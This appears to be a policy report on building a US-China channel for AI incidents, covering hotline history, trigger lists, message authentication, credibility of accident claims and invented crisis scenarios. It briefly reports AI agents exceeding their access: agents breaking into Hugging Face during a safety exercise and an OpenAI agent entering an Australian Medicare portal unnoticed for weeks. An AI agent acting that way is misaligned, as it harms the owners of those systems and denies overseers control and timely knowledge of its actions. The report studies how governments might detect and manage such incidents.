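A hotline costs very little compared with the military forces whose mistakes it may help explain. Critics worry more about false confidence, because a president might postpone other steps while waiting for a reply, or a rival might stall on the telephone while preparing an attack. A government can limit that danger by deciding in advance how long it will wait, as it would for any other deliberate delay.

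China's leaders have also taken calls when they were the ones who feared an attack. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing was worried about an American strike. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned General Li Zuocheng to say that none was coming, and he called again after the Capitol riot in January 2021. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described the calls in *Peril* (2021), and Milley later told the Senate that other senior officials had known about them. A Chinese general was willing to listen to an American explanation at a tense time, though nobody can show that the calls prevented anything.

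An unanswered call can still have some value, because it puts the caller's account on record and the message will probably reach the other side's leaders whether or not they reply. In September 2024, China gave Washington some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, although it had no standing duty to do so. Beijing may therefore find it easier to send one-way notifications than to hold unplanned conversations, which suggests that notification should be the core of any new channel.

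### The 2026 agreement on an AI incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and science officials had shaped an earlier round of talks under Biden. Fudan University's analysis of the May meeting, citing Reuters, reported that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues. The analysis described this as practical because the trade teams met most often, but predicted that they would focus on export controls and rules for AI models.

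The trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed to set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during those talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first. The ministry's version is more likely, since both governments wrote of a "next exchange". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met in Washington.

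The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
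| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts match closely enough to show a real agreement. The difference over names is mostly cosmetic, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" and the Chinese text does not use it. More importantly, neither text mentions military incidents, a response deadline or the offices that would run the line, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report.

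Bessent spoke about the channel again in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports him saying that the governments "are establishing" the line. In both accounts, the line was still unfinished seven weeks after the summit.

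The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, reported that the two sides would also draw up an action plan for a stable strategic relationship. Bessent and He both took part, but UDN lists no officials from either defence ministry, which makes it seem less likely that the channel will soon cover drones and warships.

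It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Another UDN report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said beforehand that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants. By 1 December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the session, and neither had announced that the channel was working, so the public record supports at most an agreement to build one.

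Relations had worsened by then. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and at the end of the month Washington warned American firms about the growing risks of doing business in China. Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" China, according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Trump and Xi still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. A channel that is part of the trade talks benefits from their regular meetings, but a trade dispute that interrupts the talks could also disrupt the channel.

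Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported. Sam Bresnick of CSET would count even a frank conversation about risks as a success. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but such a conversation would not establish whom a duty officer should call in an emergency.

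### Competing designs

The September agreement is loose enough to accommodate several kinds of channel.

Jiang, the Fudan scholar who proposed red lines around nuclear command networks, favours a military hotline for AI incidents. It would connect the people who control, and can stop, the drones, ships and cyber units most likely to alarm the other side. Its weakness is that China has repeatedly suspended military contact to show displeasure. The existing defence telephone link could carry such calls, but the two sides still need to agree when to use it and promise to keep it open during political disputes.

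In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 naval agreement. It would prevent some incidents as well as provide for reporting them. Navies might require an uncrewed vessel to stay well clear of crewed warships, never simulate an attack, and broadcast a standard signal when it loses contact with its operators. Officers from both sides would review incidents every year. Washington and Beijing could build on the non-binding rules they agreed on in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

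The model of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement works less well for software. Nobody can watch a cyber agent approach the way a captain can watch another ship, and the agent's owner may not want to admit that it exists. A drone may also follow every rule in testing and then break one in conditions its designers did not expect. An autonomous incidents agreement would therefore suit the South China Sea better than computer networks.

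Kelly and colleagues work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation that is developing CATALINK, a communications system to be shared by many countries. It is meant to let leaders of nuclear states exchange short, secure messages even if a war or cyberattack has disabled ordinary networks. The system would use simple devices and a mesh of radio and satellite links. Every participant could inspect the designs, because no nuclear state would trust a crisis device that only its rival understood.

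A system with many members would help if an AI incident involved a third country, or if nobody knew whose software was responsible. It would also be harder to set up, because the number of possible pairs rises from one for two countries to 36 for all nine nuclear-armed states. More people could also leak a message or send a false one. CATALINK is best understood as a backup for when other links fail. Governments would still need to agree on which events they must report.

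### Which incidents should trigger a message

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other resources in either country. Similar breaches have already occurred. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in the summer of 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if such agents entered Chinese or American infrastructure.

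Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, with the two sides concentrating on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. This would keep the number of messages manageable, but it would exclude a case in which an agent got into a nuclear command network and damaged nothing. Harm is also easier to recognise afterwards than in the hours when an explanation would be most useful.

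It would be better to combine a threshold of harm with a short list of places and behaviours that always require a message. A government should notify the other when one of its AI-enabled systems:

- enters the other country's territory, or an important network there, without orders
- fires a weapon at, or collides with, the other country's forces
- stops responding to its operators and might reach the other country
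- touches early-warning or nuclear command systems, whether or not it does any damage.

Governments are unlikely to report secret operations they ordered, so the list covers only accidents and unauthorised acts. Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Notification suits accidents, but the victim of a deliberate attack would use the channel to ask questions or give a warning.

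The owner of an AI system may also be the last to learn that it caused an incident. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report indicates that the company took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out. Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even with such rules, either government must be able to ask about any event that alarms it, and the other must be required to investigate.

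### Duty officers and levels of contact

The channel needs people on duty at each end at all hours who can read the other side's language and have some technical knowledge. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Safety institutes are not normally staffed overnight, but the US State Department's risk reduction centre is, and engineers could be on call to support it. The Treasury, which leads the current talks, is a less obvious choice for handling messages about military incidents.

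Most incidents should stay with officials who can resolve them. The times below are illustrative, and the two governments would have to test which ones they could meet.

| Level | Who communicates | What they do | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty officers | Send, confirm and pass on messages | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Engineers and cyber investigators | Identify the system, help to stop it, preserve evidence | 2 hours |
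| 3 | Senior security and military officials | Explain intentions, agree on a pause, give warnings | Same day |
| 4 | Presidents | Settle what nobody else has authority to decide | As soon as level 3 requests it |

Reports of some incidents should skip the usual levels of command. Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command and control or infrastructure of similar importance. The American and Chinese duty officers would need written permission to wake senior officials. Without it, the Chinese officer in particular might wait for orders while the report moved slowly through the usual offices.

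Sharing evidence is also risky, because details of an intrusion can reveal how a company's model works or how a spy agency detected the intrusion. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A practical rule would let engineers send only what the other side needs to recognise and stop the system, such as network addresses or a drone's identification number. It would also bar both sides from using the information for trade or intelligence. Neither side could verify that the other obeyed, so officials should assume that whatever they send will reach the rival's spies.

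### Proving who is calling

On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began their attack on Mumbai, Pakistan's president took a threatening call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister. The newspaper *Dawn* later reported that the caller was an impostor and that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert. Anyone can now copy a politician's voice from recordings. In 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that someone had used AI to imitate Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to at least three foreign ministers.

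An incident channel should never rely on a familiar voice, because speech can now be faked. The designers of the 1963 hotline chose text for other reasons, but text also avoids this risk. Every message should carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the recipient can check. If someone changes a word, the check fails. The two sides should exchange the keys for checking signatures in person through their embassies, much as they once delivered encryption tapes.

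Leaders may still want to talk, because tone and hesitation can convey things that text does not. The duty officers should first agree on the call by signed message, then connect it over the channel's own equipment. If a call arrives by any other route, the recipient should hang up and ring back. A signature proves which office sent a message, but not that the message is true or that the officer sent it freely.

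### A duty to acknowledge

The simplest new rule, and perhaps the most useful, would require the side that receives a message to confirm within 15 minutes that a person had read it, and to say when to expect a fuller answer. By confirming, that side would not be admitting anything or accepting any account of the facts. The rule fits Freeman's explanation of Chinese silence, because a duty officer could send the confirmation before the leadership had agreed on anything.

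Acknowledgements would also make silence more informative. Suppose an American committee thinks that there is a 10% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate attack. It expects a rival who is attacking to ignore a message 80% of the time, and on past experience it expects an innocent rival to ignore one 60% of the time. If nobody answers, the chance of an attack rises only to about 13%:

*(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13*

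If an innocent rival fails to answer only 2% of the time, silence raises the chance that the rival is guilty to about 82%. The numbers are invented, but they show that when a channel is reliable, a broken cable could be mistaken for evidence of war. The two governments would need a second circuit on a different route and regular test messages, as the hotline had from the start. If both circuits failed, the officers should try the embassies before drawing any conclusion.

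A state that uses silence as leverage could break the duty whenever it liked, but it would at least be breaking a specific promise by its own leaders, and the tests would reveal any breach within days. Washington and Beijing could also agree not to suspend the duty officers' link over Taiwan, chips or tariffs, even if one of them cancelled every other meeting.

### Russia's place

Russia is not a party to the AI incident channel. It has the most extensive set of older arrangements with the United States, and it and China have had an agreement since 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. None of these arrangements was designed for AI. The 1971 duty to report interference with warning systems and the cyber messages agreed in 2013 are the closest to what AI incidents would require, so Washington and Moscow could extend them without creating a new institution. Poor relations since the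 invasion of Ukraine make such an extension unlikely soon.

Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism for the three countries. The joint declaration, which appears in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), is more modest. In its passage on nuclear weapons, the three countries promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but do not mention a crisis line or AI.

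Xi's proposal would still address a weakness in a two-country channel. If an AI agent of unknown origin entered an American warning network, Beijing could truthfully deny owning it, and Washington would then have to put the same question to Moscow through a different office under older rules. A modest start would be to use a common form for such questions and send it through the existing American and Russian centres and the planned Chinese link, which would require no new hotline.

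## Explaining an incident and being believed

Once a message arrives, the recipient still has to decide whether it is true. A government whose drone strayed because of a software fault would call the incident an accident, but so would a government that had sent the drone on purpose. The victim therefore learns almost nothing from the statement alone.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because it costs the speaker no more to make when it is false than when it is true. A costly signal is an action that would cost a guilty government more than an innocent one. If B is the benefit of being believed, the signal separates the two when:

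*cost to an innocent government < B < cost to a guilty government*

Suppose a state's uncrewed ship rams a rival's patrol boat, and the state then withdraws its other uncrewed ships from the area for a week. The withdrawal helps the rival believe that the collision was an accident, because a state trying to start a blockade would have to abandon it, while a state that had made a mistake would lose only a week of patrols.

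Most signals separate the innocent from the guilty only partly. Say the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that the ramming was deliberate. Every owner would deny it, so a denial leaves the estimate at 30%. But if innocent owners withdraw their ships 90% of the time and guilty ones 30% of the time, a withdrawal cuts the estimate to about 13%:

*(0.30 × 0.30) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.125*

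The table lists five steps that could support a denial. Each also gives the rival information that the owner might prefer to keep.

| Step | Why it is harder for an attacker | What else the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | It ends the operation, unless one blow was enough | How quickly the owner can control the system, and which units depend on it |
| Stand forces down | It gives up the readiness needed for a second attack | Where the forces are, and how long they take to get ready again |
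| Share logs | Forged records must match what the victim's own sensors recorded | What the software can do and where it is weak |
| Pay compensation | It is hardly harder at all for a rich attacker | Little about the military, though the payment may look like an admission of liability |
| Accept a joint inquiry | Investigators might find the order to attack | Staff, procedures, sites and equipment |

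The victim most urgently needs to know whether another attack is coming. Stopping the system and standing forces down help the victim judge this within minutes or hours, if it can see them happen. Logs and inquiries are better evidence of whether anyone intended the first attack, but they take days or months.

An innocent government that expects retaliation may also refuse some of these steps, because standing its forces down could leave them exposed. A refusal in a tense crisis is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

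### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 other people. In mid-June, President Clinton sent Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, to Beijing to explain.

Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, said that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. The CIA had a street address for it but no coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the position from the building numbers on parallel streets, which followed a different sequence, and his estimate fell on the embassy.

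Staff then checked the target against databases of places that NATO should not bomb, but the databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Later reviewers considered the target's military value and the risk to its neighbours but never asked whether it was the right building. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake, but after missed phone calls and poor follow-up, his doubts never reached senior commanders.

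China rejected this account. In *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs spokesman said that American maps clearly marked the embassy, that the procurement agency was half a kilometre away and that the two buildings looked completely different. He also found it hard to believe that several people had neglected their duties and that every level of review had then missed the error.

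That last argument is reasonable if the checks were independent. If each of three independent checks misses a mistake 10% of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. But Pickering explained that staff had not built the databases independently, so the same old address appeared in all of them. If three checks depend on one wrong entry, they can fail together as often as any one of them fails alone. A joint failure was more likely than it looked from Beijing, though China had only the American government's word for how the databases worked.

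Other facts were consistent with both an accident and a deliberate attack. Dumbaugh (2000) notes in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a report for Congress, that this was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign. The agency's inexperience in selecting targets made an error more likely, but a spy agency's involvement also made it easy to suspect a deliberate attack. Robert Manning of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the bombs had reportedly hit the centre of China's spying operation in Europe. He doubted that the Chinese would believe any explanation.

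The bombs fell at 5.46 p.m. Washington time, and American officials could hardly have apologised much sooner than they did, expressing regret in at least four statements the next day. China called an emergency meeting of the Security Council, which began about ten hours after the bombing, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999). Dumbaugh cites Western press accounts that the Chinese government did not publicise the American apologies until 11 May, after days of violent protests outside American diplomatic buildings.

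Jiang Zemin did not speak to Clinton until 14 May. He had talked to Boris Yeltsin on the Moscow–Beijing hotline four days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999), so he could take calls that week and evidently chose not to take Clinton's. When they spoke, Jiang acknowledged the apology and asked for a full investigation with public results, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

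On 30 July, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, calling the payment voluntary so as not to admit legal liability. In December, it agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage that protesters had done. The two American sums came to about a hundredth of one per cent of the annual US defence budget. They were poor evidence of innocence because a guilty government could have paid them just as easily.

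Admitting incompetence was somewhat more damaging to the United States. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999) told a congressional committee that, as CIA director, he was ultimately responsible for the part intelligence had played. In April 2000, the agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. China again rejected the explanation and demanded that Washington punish those responsible, although Dumbaugh had understood the December settlement to rule out further such demands.

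The dispute faded without China accepting the American account. Beijing suspended military contacts and two other dialogues, but it did not use force. The bombing had happened thousands of kilometres from China and had not weakened its defences, so Chinese leaders could disbelieve the explanation without fearing another attack.

### The Indian missile in Pakistan

Pakistan's air force detected a fast object over India at 6.43 p.m. on 9 March 2022. Seven minutes later it crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Foreign Office urges international community to take notice of incident*. The object was a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which damaged property but hurt nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* describes the launch as almost certainly the first time one nuclear-armed state had accidentally fired a missile at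 another.

India said nothing publicly for two days. Pakistan's military spokesman announced the missile's crash on the evening of 10 March, and India's defence ministry responded on 11 March. It blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

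A 1991 agreement between the two countries, quoted in Bukhari and Javed's *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, already required each side to investigate accidental violations of the other's airspace promptly and to inform the other's air force of the results without delay. A more specific 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missile tests.

Pakistan's restraint cannot have depended on India's explanation, because India had not yet given one. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong. No government has confirmed this. The Indian missile had come alone, and Pakistan's spokesman said the next day that it was certainly unarmed.

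The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* credits a recent ceasefire and India's repeated expressions of regret with keeping the accident from becoming a crisis. The ceasefire could have helped on the first evening, but the expressions of regret could only have helped later, by making it easier for Pakistan to stay calm.

NDTV's *Indian Missile Accident Nearly Led to Pak Retaliation* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, India also did not use the hotline between the two armies' commanders, and the Indian air force moved to shut down its missile systems. If so, India took the step that would have reassured Pakistan most but did not tell anyone there. In a single call, India could have told Pakistan that the missile was Indian and unarmed and that no others would follow.

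Pakistan treated India's silence as evidence against India. Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* lists the questions that Pakistan's foreign ministry asked, including why the missile had not destroyed itself, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance and whether rogue personnel had launched it. Pakistan wanted a joint inquiry, but India held its own and dismissed three air force officers in August. In *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022), Pakistan's foreign ministry called the findings inadequate and again demanded a joint inquiry.

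By then the explanation had changed from a technical malfunction to individual errors. Pickering likewise admitted that some early American statements about Belgrade had been "confused and contradictory". Accounts change as investigators learn more, but a suspicious rival sees each change as a new cover story. In its first message, the owner should therefore state what it has confirmed and what it has stopped, without committing to a cause.

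Some Pakistanis never accepted that the launch was accidental. Khalid Kidwai, who once ran the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, argued that nobody could have launched such a missile without political approval and weeks of planning. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* quotes his conclusion that "the launch was no accident". His reasoning assumes that India's safeguards worked, but India said they had not.

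### What AI changes

American investigators could describe each step that led to the embassy bombing, and China still did not believe them. A government whose neural network chose the wrong target might have to say that it did not know why. That answer could be honest, but it would also be convenient for a government that had attacked deliberately.

The rival's main concern, however, is whether a person ordered the act, and the owner can address that without explaining how the model works internally. Records of commands, software versions and operators' messages would show what people had told the system to do. Engineers could also rerun the same version on the same data while the rival's experts watched. If the system repeated the mistake, that would show the fault was real, though someone might still have planted it on purpose. A model whose answers vary from run to run might not repeat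 the mistake.

A hacker or a third country might cause an attack by taking over a drone or corrupting the data it relies on. The owner could then truthfully say that someone else was responsible, but to prove it, the owner would have to show how the intruder got in, revealing a weakness that the rival could exploit. The intruder might also have altered the logs.

A government can protect its logs in advance against the suspicion that it rewrote them. Every hour, its software could calculate a hash of the log, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character. The government would give each code to the rival or to a neutral party, but keep the log itself. After an incident, it could hand over the log for the relevant hour, and the rival could check that it still produced the same code. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the log since the code was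 calculated, but not that the log was complete or accurate at that point. A government planning an attack could send its orders by a route it did not log.

#### Companies that find out first

The evidence may also belong to a company, which may take weeks to notice that anything has happened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. This was not a military attack, but it is a rare example of a measurable delay between an AI agent's intrusion and a government learning about it.

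The whole delay was 84 days. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to become aware of the access, depending on which day in August it did so, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A rule that gave companies three days to report an incident they knew about would have shortened the delay by between 7 and 37 days. Australia would still have waited at least 47 days, so faster detection would have mattered more than faster reporting. To detect such access sooner, companies would have to record which outside systems their agents contact and look for connections that nobody authorised.

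Such a delay could make an honest government look like a liar. If the agent had entered a Chinese government network instead, and Beijing had asked Washington about it in July, American officials would have checked their own agencies, found nothing and denied responsibility. In September they would have had to withdraw the denial, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt the next one. A safer reply in July would have been that, as far as officials knew, no American agency had ordered the intrusion, and that they were asking the companies.

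### Shared terms and technical checks

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, suggested in the exchange with Sisson that the United States and China develop a common taxonomy of the ways AI systems fail and the incidents that can follow. It would sort them by risk, by the number of scenarios that could produce them and by how soon the technology will be ready for military use. The two countries would also share their methods for testing military AI, though not the code, and agree on standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects.

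Kahl also proposes common definitions of intentional and accidental disruption or destruction. These would help officers understand each other. If an American reports an "unauthorised disruption", for example, a Chinese officer needs to know whether a person broke the rules or the software did. But a duty officer can't classify a new incident by intent, because nobody has established the intent yet. The first report should therefore describe what people can observe, such as the type of system, its location, the damage and whether it is still operating. Investigators could add the cause later.

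In the same exchange, Sun Chenghao says crisis channels should include technical means of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act, but he does not specify the tests. He separately suggests that militaries keep regular reports of surprising decisions by their AI systems, such as a drone misidentifying a target. These reports could supply some of the evidence. If a military had recorded a fault in March, before there was an incident to explain, its claim that the same fault caused a collision in August would be more believable. If it had also sent the rival a hash of the report in March, the rival could check that the report wasn't written after the collision. However, the rival might then ask why the military kept flying a drone it knew was faulty.

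The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes a more formal arrangement in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information in normal times, set notification procedures, and review incidents together afterwards. Industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would also take part, which makes sense if companies hold the logs.

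As Kahl points out, the openness needed to convince a rival may also expose weaknesses or help the rival's spies, so one or both sides may refuse any of these proposals. Exchanging definitions and testing methods reveals least, so it is a sensible place to start. It would make honest explanations easier to understand, though it would not make lying much harder.

### Who is responsible for an AI accident

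If governments routinely accept "the AI did it" as an explanation, they may encourage deliberate attacks. A state could send drones towards a rival's coast to see how quickly its radars respond, and describe each flight as a malfunction. Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, similarly fears that India might launch a missile deliberately to test Pakistan's reaction and then mistake restraint for weakness.

One reply is to hold a state responsible for what its systems do, whatever the cause. China took roughly this position in 1999, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the embassy bombing an internationally wrongful act for which the United States owed full compensation.

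International law partly supports this. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The general rules do not require proof of intent, though particular obligations may. A navy whose drone sank a foreign boat could therefore owe compensation even if nobody found out why it happened. A state is usually responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own, though it may also have a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries.

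Governments could close that gap by treaty, as they did for space. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault, and covers private launches too. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. A similar rule for AI agents would give governments a strong reason to supervise the companies that run them.

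Compensation would not deter every probe, because a drone that tests a radar may do no damage. The state that owns the drone should therefore have duties beyond payment, such as stopping the system, telling the other side what it has corrected, and keeping similar systems out of the area until it has tested them. This exclusion could last longer after each repeated incident. A state that was only probing would then lose access to the place it wanted to study.

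Strict responsibility could also tempt an owner to hide an accident. To discourage this, governments could allow a shorter exclusion when the owner reports the incident before the victim asks. They would also need to agree that responsibility for the damage does not by itself entitle the victim to retaliate as if the attack had been deliberate. The victim could then demand payment and a halt without first deciding whether to believe the owner's explanation. China did something similar in 1999, when it accepted American money but continued to reject the American explanation.

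## Three incidents worked through step by step

The three incidents in this section are invented. Each assumes that the United States and China have adopted the committee, pauses and channel proposed earlier, most of which did not exist in late 2026. Some of the details come from exercises in which officials and experts played through similar crises.

| Invented incident | Time to respond | Main remedy | Assumption changed afterwards |
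|---|---|---|---|
| A warning system reports a small missile launch | 12 minutes | Survivable forces and rules set in advance | The warning is true |
| An uncrewed vessel kills sailors | About a day | A hold on retaliation and a military channel | The rival does not answer |
| An AI agent turns up in a nuclear command network | Days | A full committee and an exchange of technical evidence | The log is forged |

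### A missile warning during a Taiwan crisis

During a standoff over Taiwan, American warning software reports three missiles rising from a Chinese submarine in the eastern Pacific. They would land in about 12 minutes, somewhere between Seattle and the missile silos in Montana.

| Minute | What people know | What the rules tell them to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software reports three missiles with 96% confidence | Officers open each sensor's own readings |
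| 3 | The satellite shows one steady heat source, not three rising ones | Officers report a doubtful warning, and bomber crews at the threatened bases start their engines |
| 6 | The coastal radar should see missiles by now and shows none | Officers pass on the satellite and radar readings separately |
| 10 | The president joins the conference | The president gives no launch order |
| 12 | No sensor detects an explosion | Officers stand the crews down |
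| 40 | Analysts trace the heat to a burning tanker near the submarine's last known position | Washington tells Beijing why the bombers started their engines |

The software had combined the satellite data with intelligence about where Chinese submarines were. It would have dismissed the fire in a calmer week with no submarine nearby.

On Blair's timeline, the decision window is minus eight minutes. If the president ordered a launch at minute 10, the first American missiles would leave their silos at about minute 15. Warheads from a real attack would land at minute 12, before those missiles could launch. If the warning were false, the absence of explosions at minute 12 would show it, but officials might not manage to cancel the order in the remaining three minutes or so.

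The president therefore needs a rule, settled before the crisis, that the United States will not launch in response to a small attack until sensors have detected explosions. The United States could still retaliate after waiting, because three missiles, even with several warheads each, could not destroy most of its roughly 400 land-based missiles or reach its submarines at sea.

This arrangement could first fail at minute 1. If the screen shows only the combined figure of 96%, officers have nothing to compare it with, and everyone they brief will hear the same number. Neither the Biden–Xi pledge nor a law requiring human control would catch the error. AI Frontiers notes that Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human, in this case the president, in the loop for nuclear decisions.

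The president may also be new to the job. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) scenario for a study of nuclear escalation is set on 1 February 2029, just after a new American president has taken office. A new president may never have rehearsed a missile warning, so officials should explain the rule by inauguration day.

A crisis committee could not meet in time, and even a Chinese duty officer who acknowledged a message within the 15-minute target would reply after the predicted impact. The channel is still useful at minute 40, because Beijing might begin preparations of its own if it detected the bombers' preparations and heard nothing. The Quincy Institute reports that Chinese leaders have tended to treat American military movements as more credible signals than diplomatic messages, and have at times regarded defensive alerts as escalation.

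China could face a similar warning. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast, and China has seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the attack is nuclear. A missile from a nearby submarine would probably still fly for several minutes, so "seconds" can only mean the time left after detection and briefing. But the software would still have cut China's time to decide without anyone in Washington intending it. That is a reason to require a commander's approval before the system switches to a submarine.

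#### If the warning is true

Suppose the satellite shows three rising heat sources at minute 3 and the radar tracks three missiles at minute 6. At minute 10, the president has still not ordered a launch. At minute 12, nuclear warheads destroy a submarine base near Seattle.

The losses would be terrible, but an order at minute 10 would not have prevented them, and the president now has hours to choose a response. Before the explosions, even a correct warning might not have shown whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Sun Chenghao, in his reply to Sisson, writes that distinguishing conventional from nuclear delivery systems is often technically infeasible.

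The weakest point moves from the warning screen to the communications after the attack. If the president is dead or out of contact, a lawful successor must be able to reach the forces. If officials doubt that a successor could do so, they have a reason to press for a launch order at minute 10, and the rule may be abandoned under that pressure.

The rule also depends on the attack being small. If warning systems reported several hundred missiles, an attack large enough to threaten the silos, the president would face the older argument about launch on warning. Since faulty software can display 300 missiles as easily as three, officers need independent confirmation of how large an attack is, as well as whether it is happening.

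### An uncrewed vessel that kills sailors

A Chinese uncrewed patrol vessel opens fire on an American destroyer near the Taiwan Strait and kills three sailors. A crewed Chinese coast guard ship is a few kilometres away.

| Time after the shots | What people know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | The vessel is still firing | The destroyer sinks it but does not fire on the coast guard ship |
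| 15 minutes | Four more uncrewed vessels are nearby | An American duty officer asks China to stop them, and Washington rules out strikes on Chinese territory and crewed ships for 24 hours |
| 30 minutes | A Chinese duty officer has read the message | The officer promises a fuller answer within three hours |
| 2 hours | American radar shows that the four vessels have stopped | American ships keep their distance |
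| 5 hours | A sailor's video is online, and members of Congress demand retaliation | The president announces the deaths and explains what investigators are checking |
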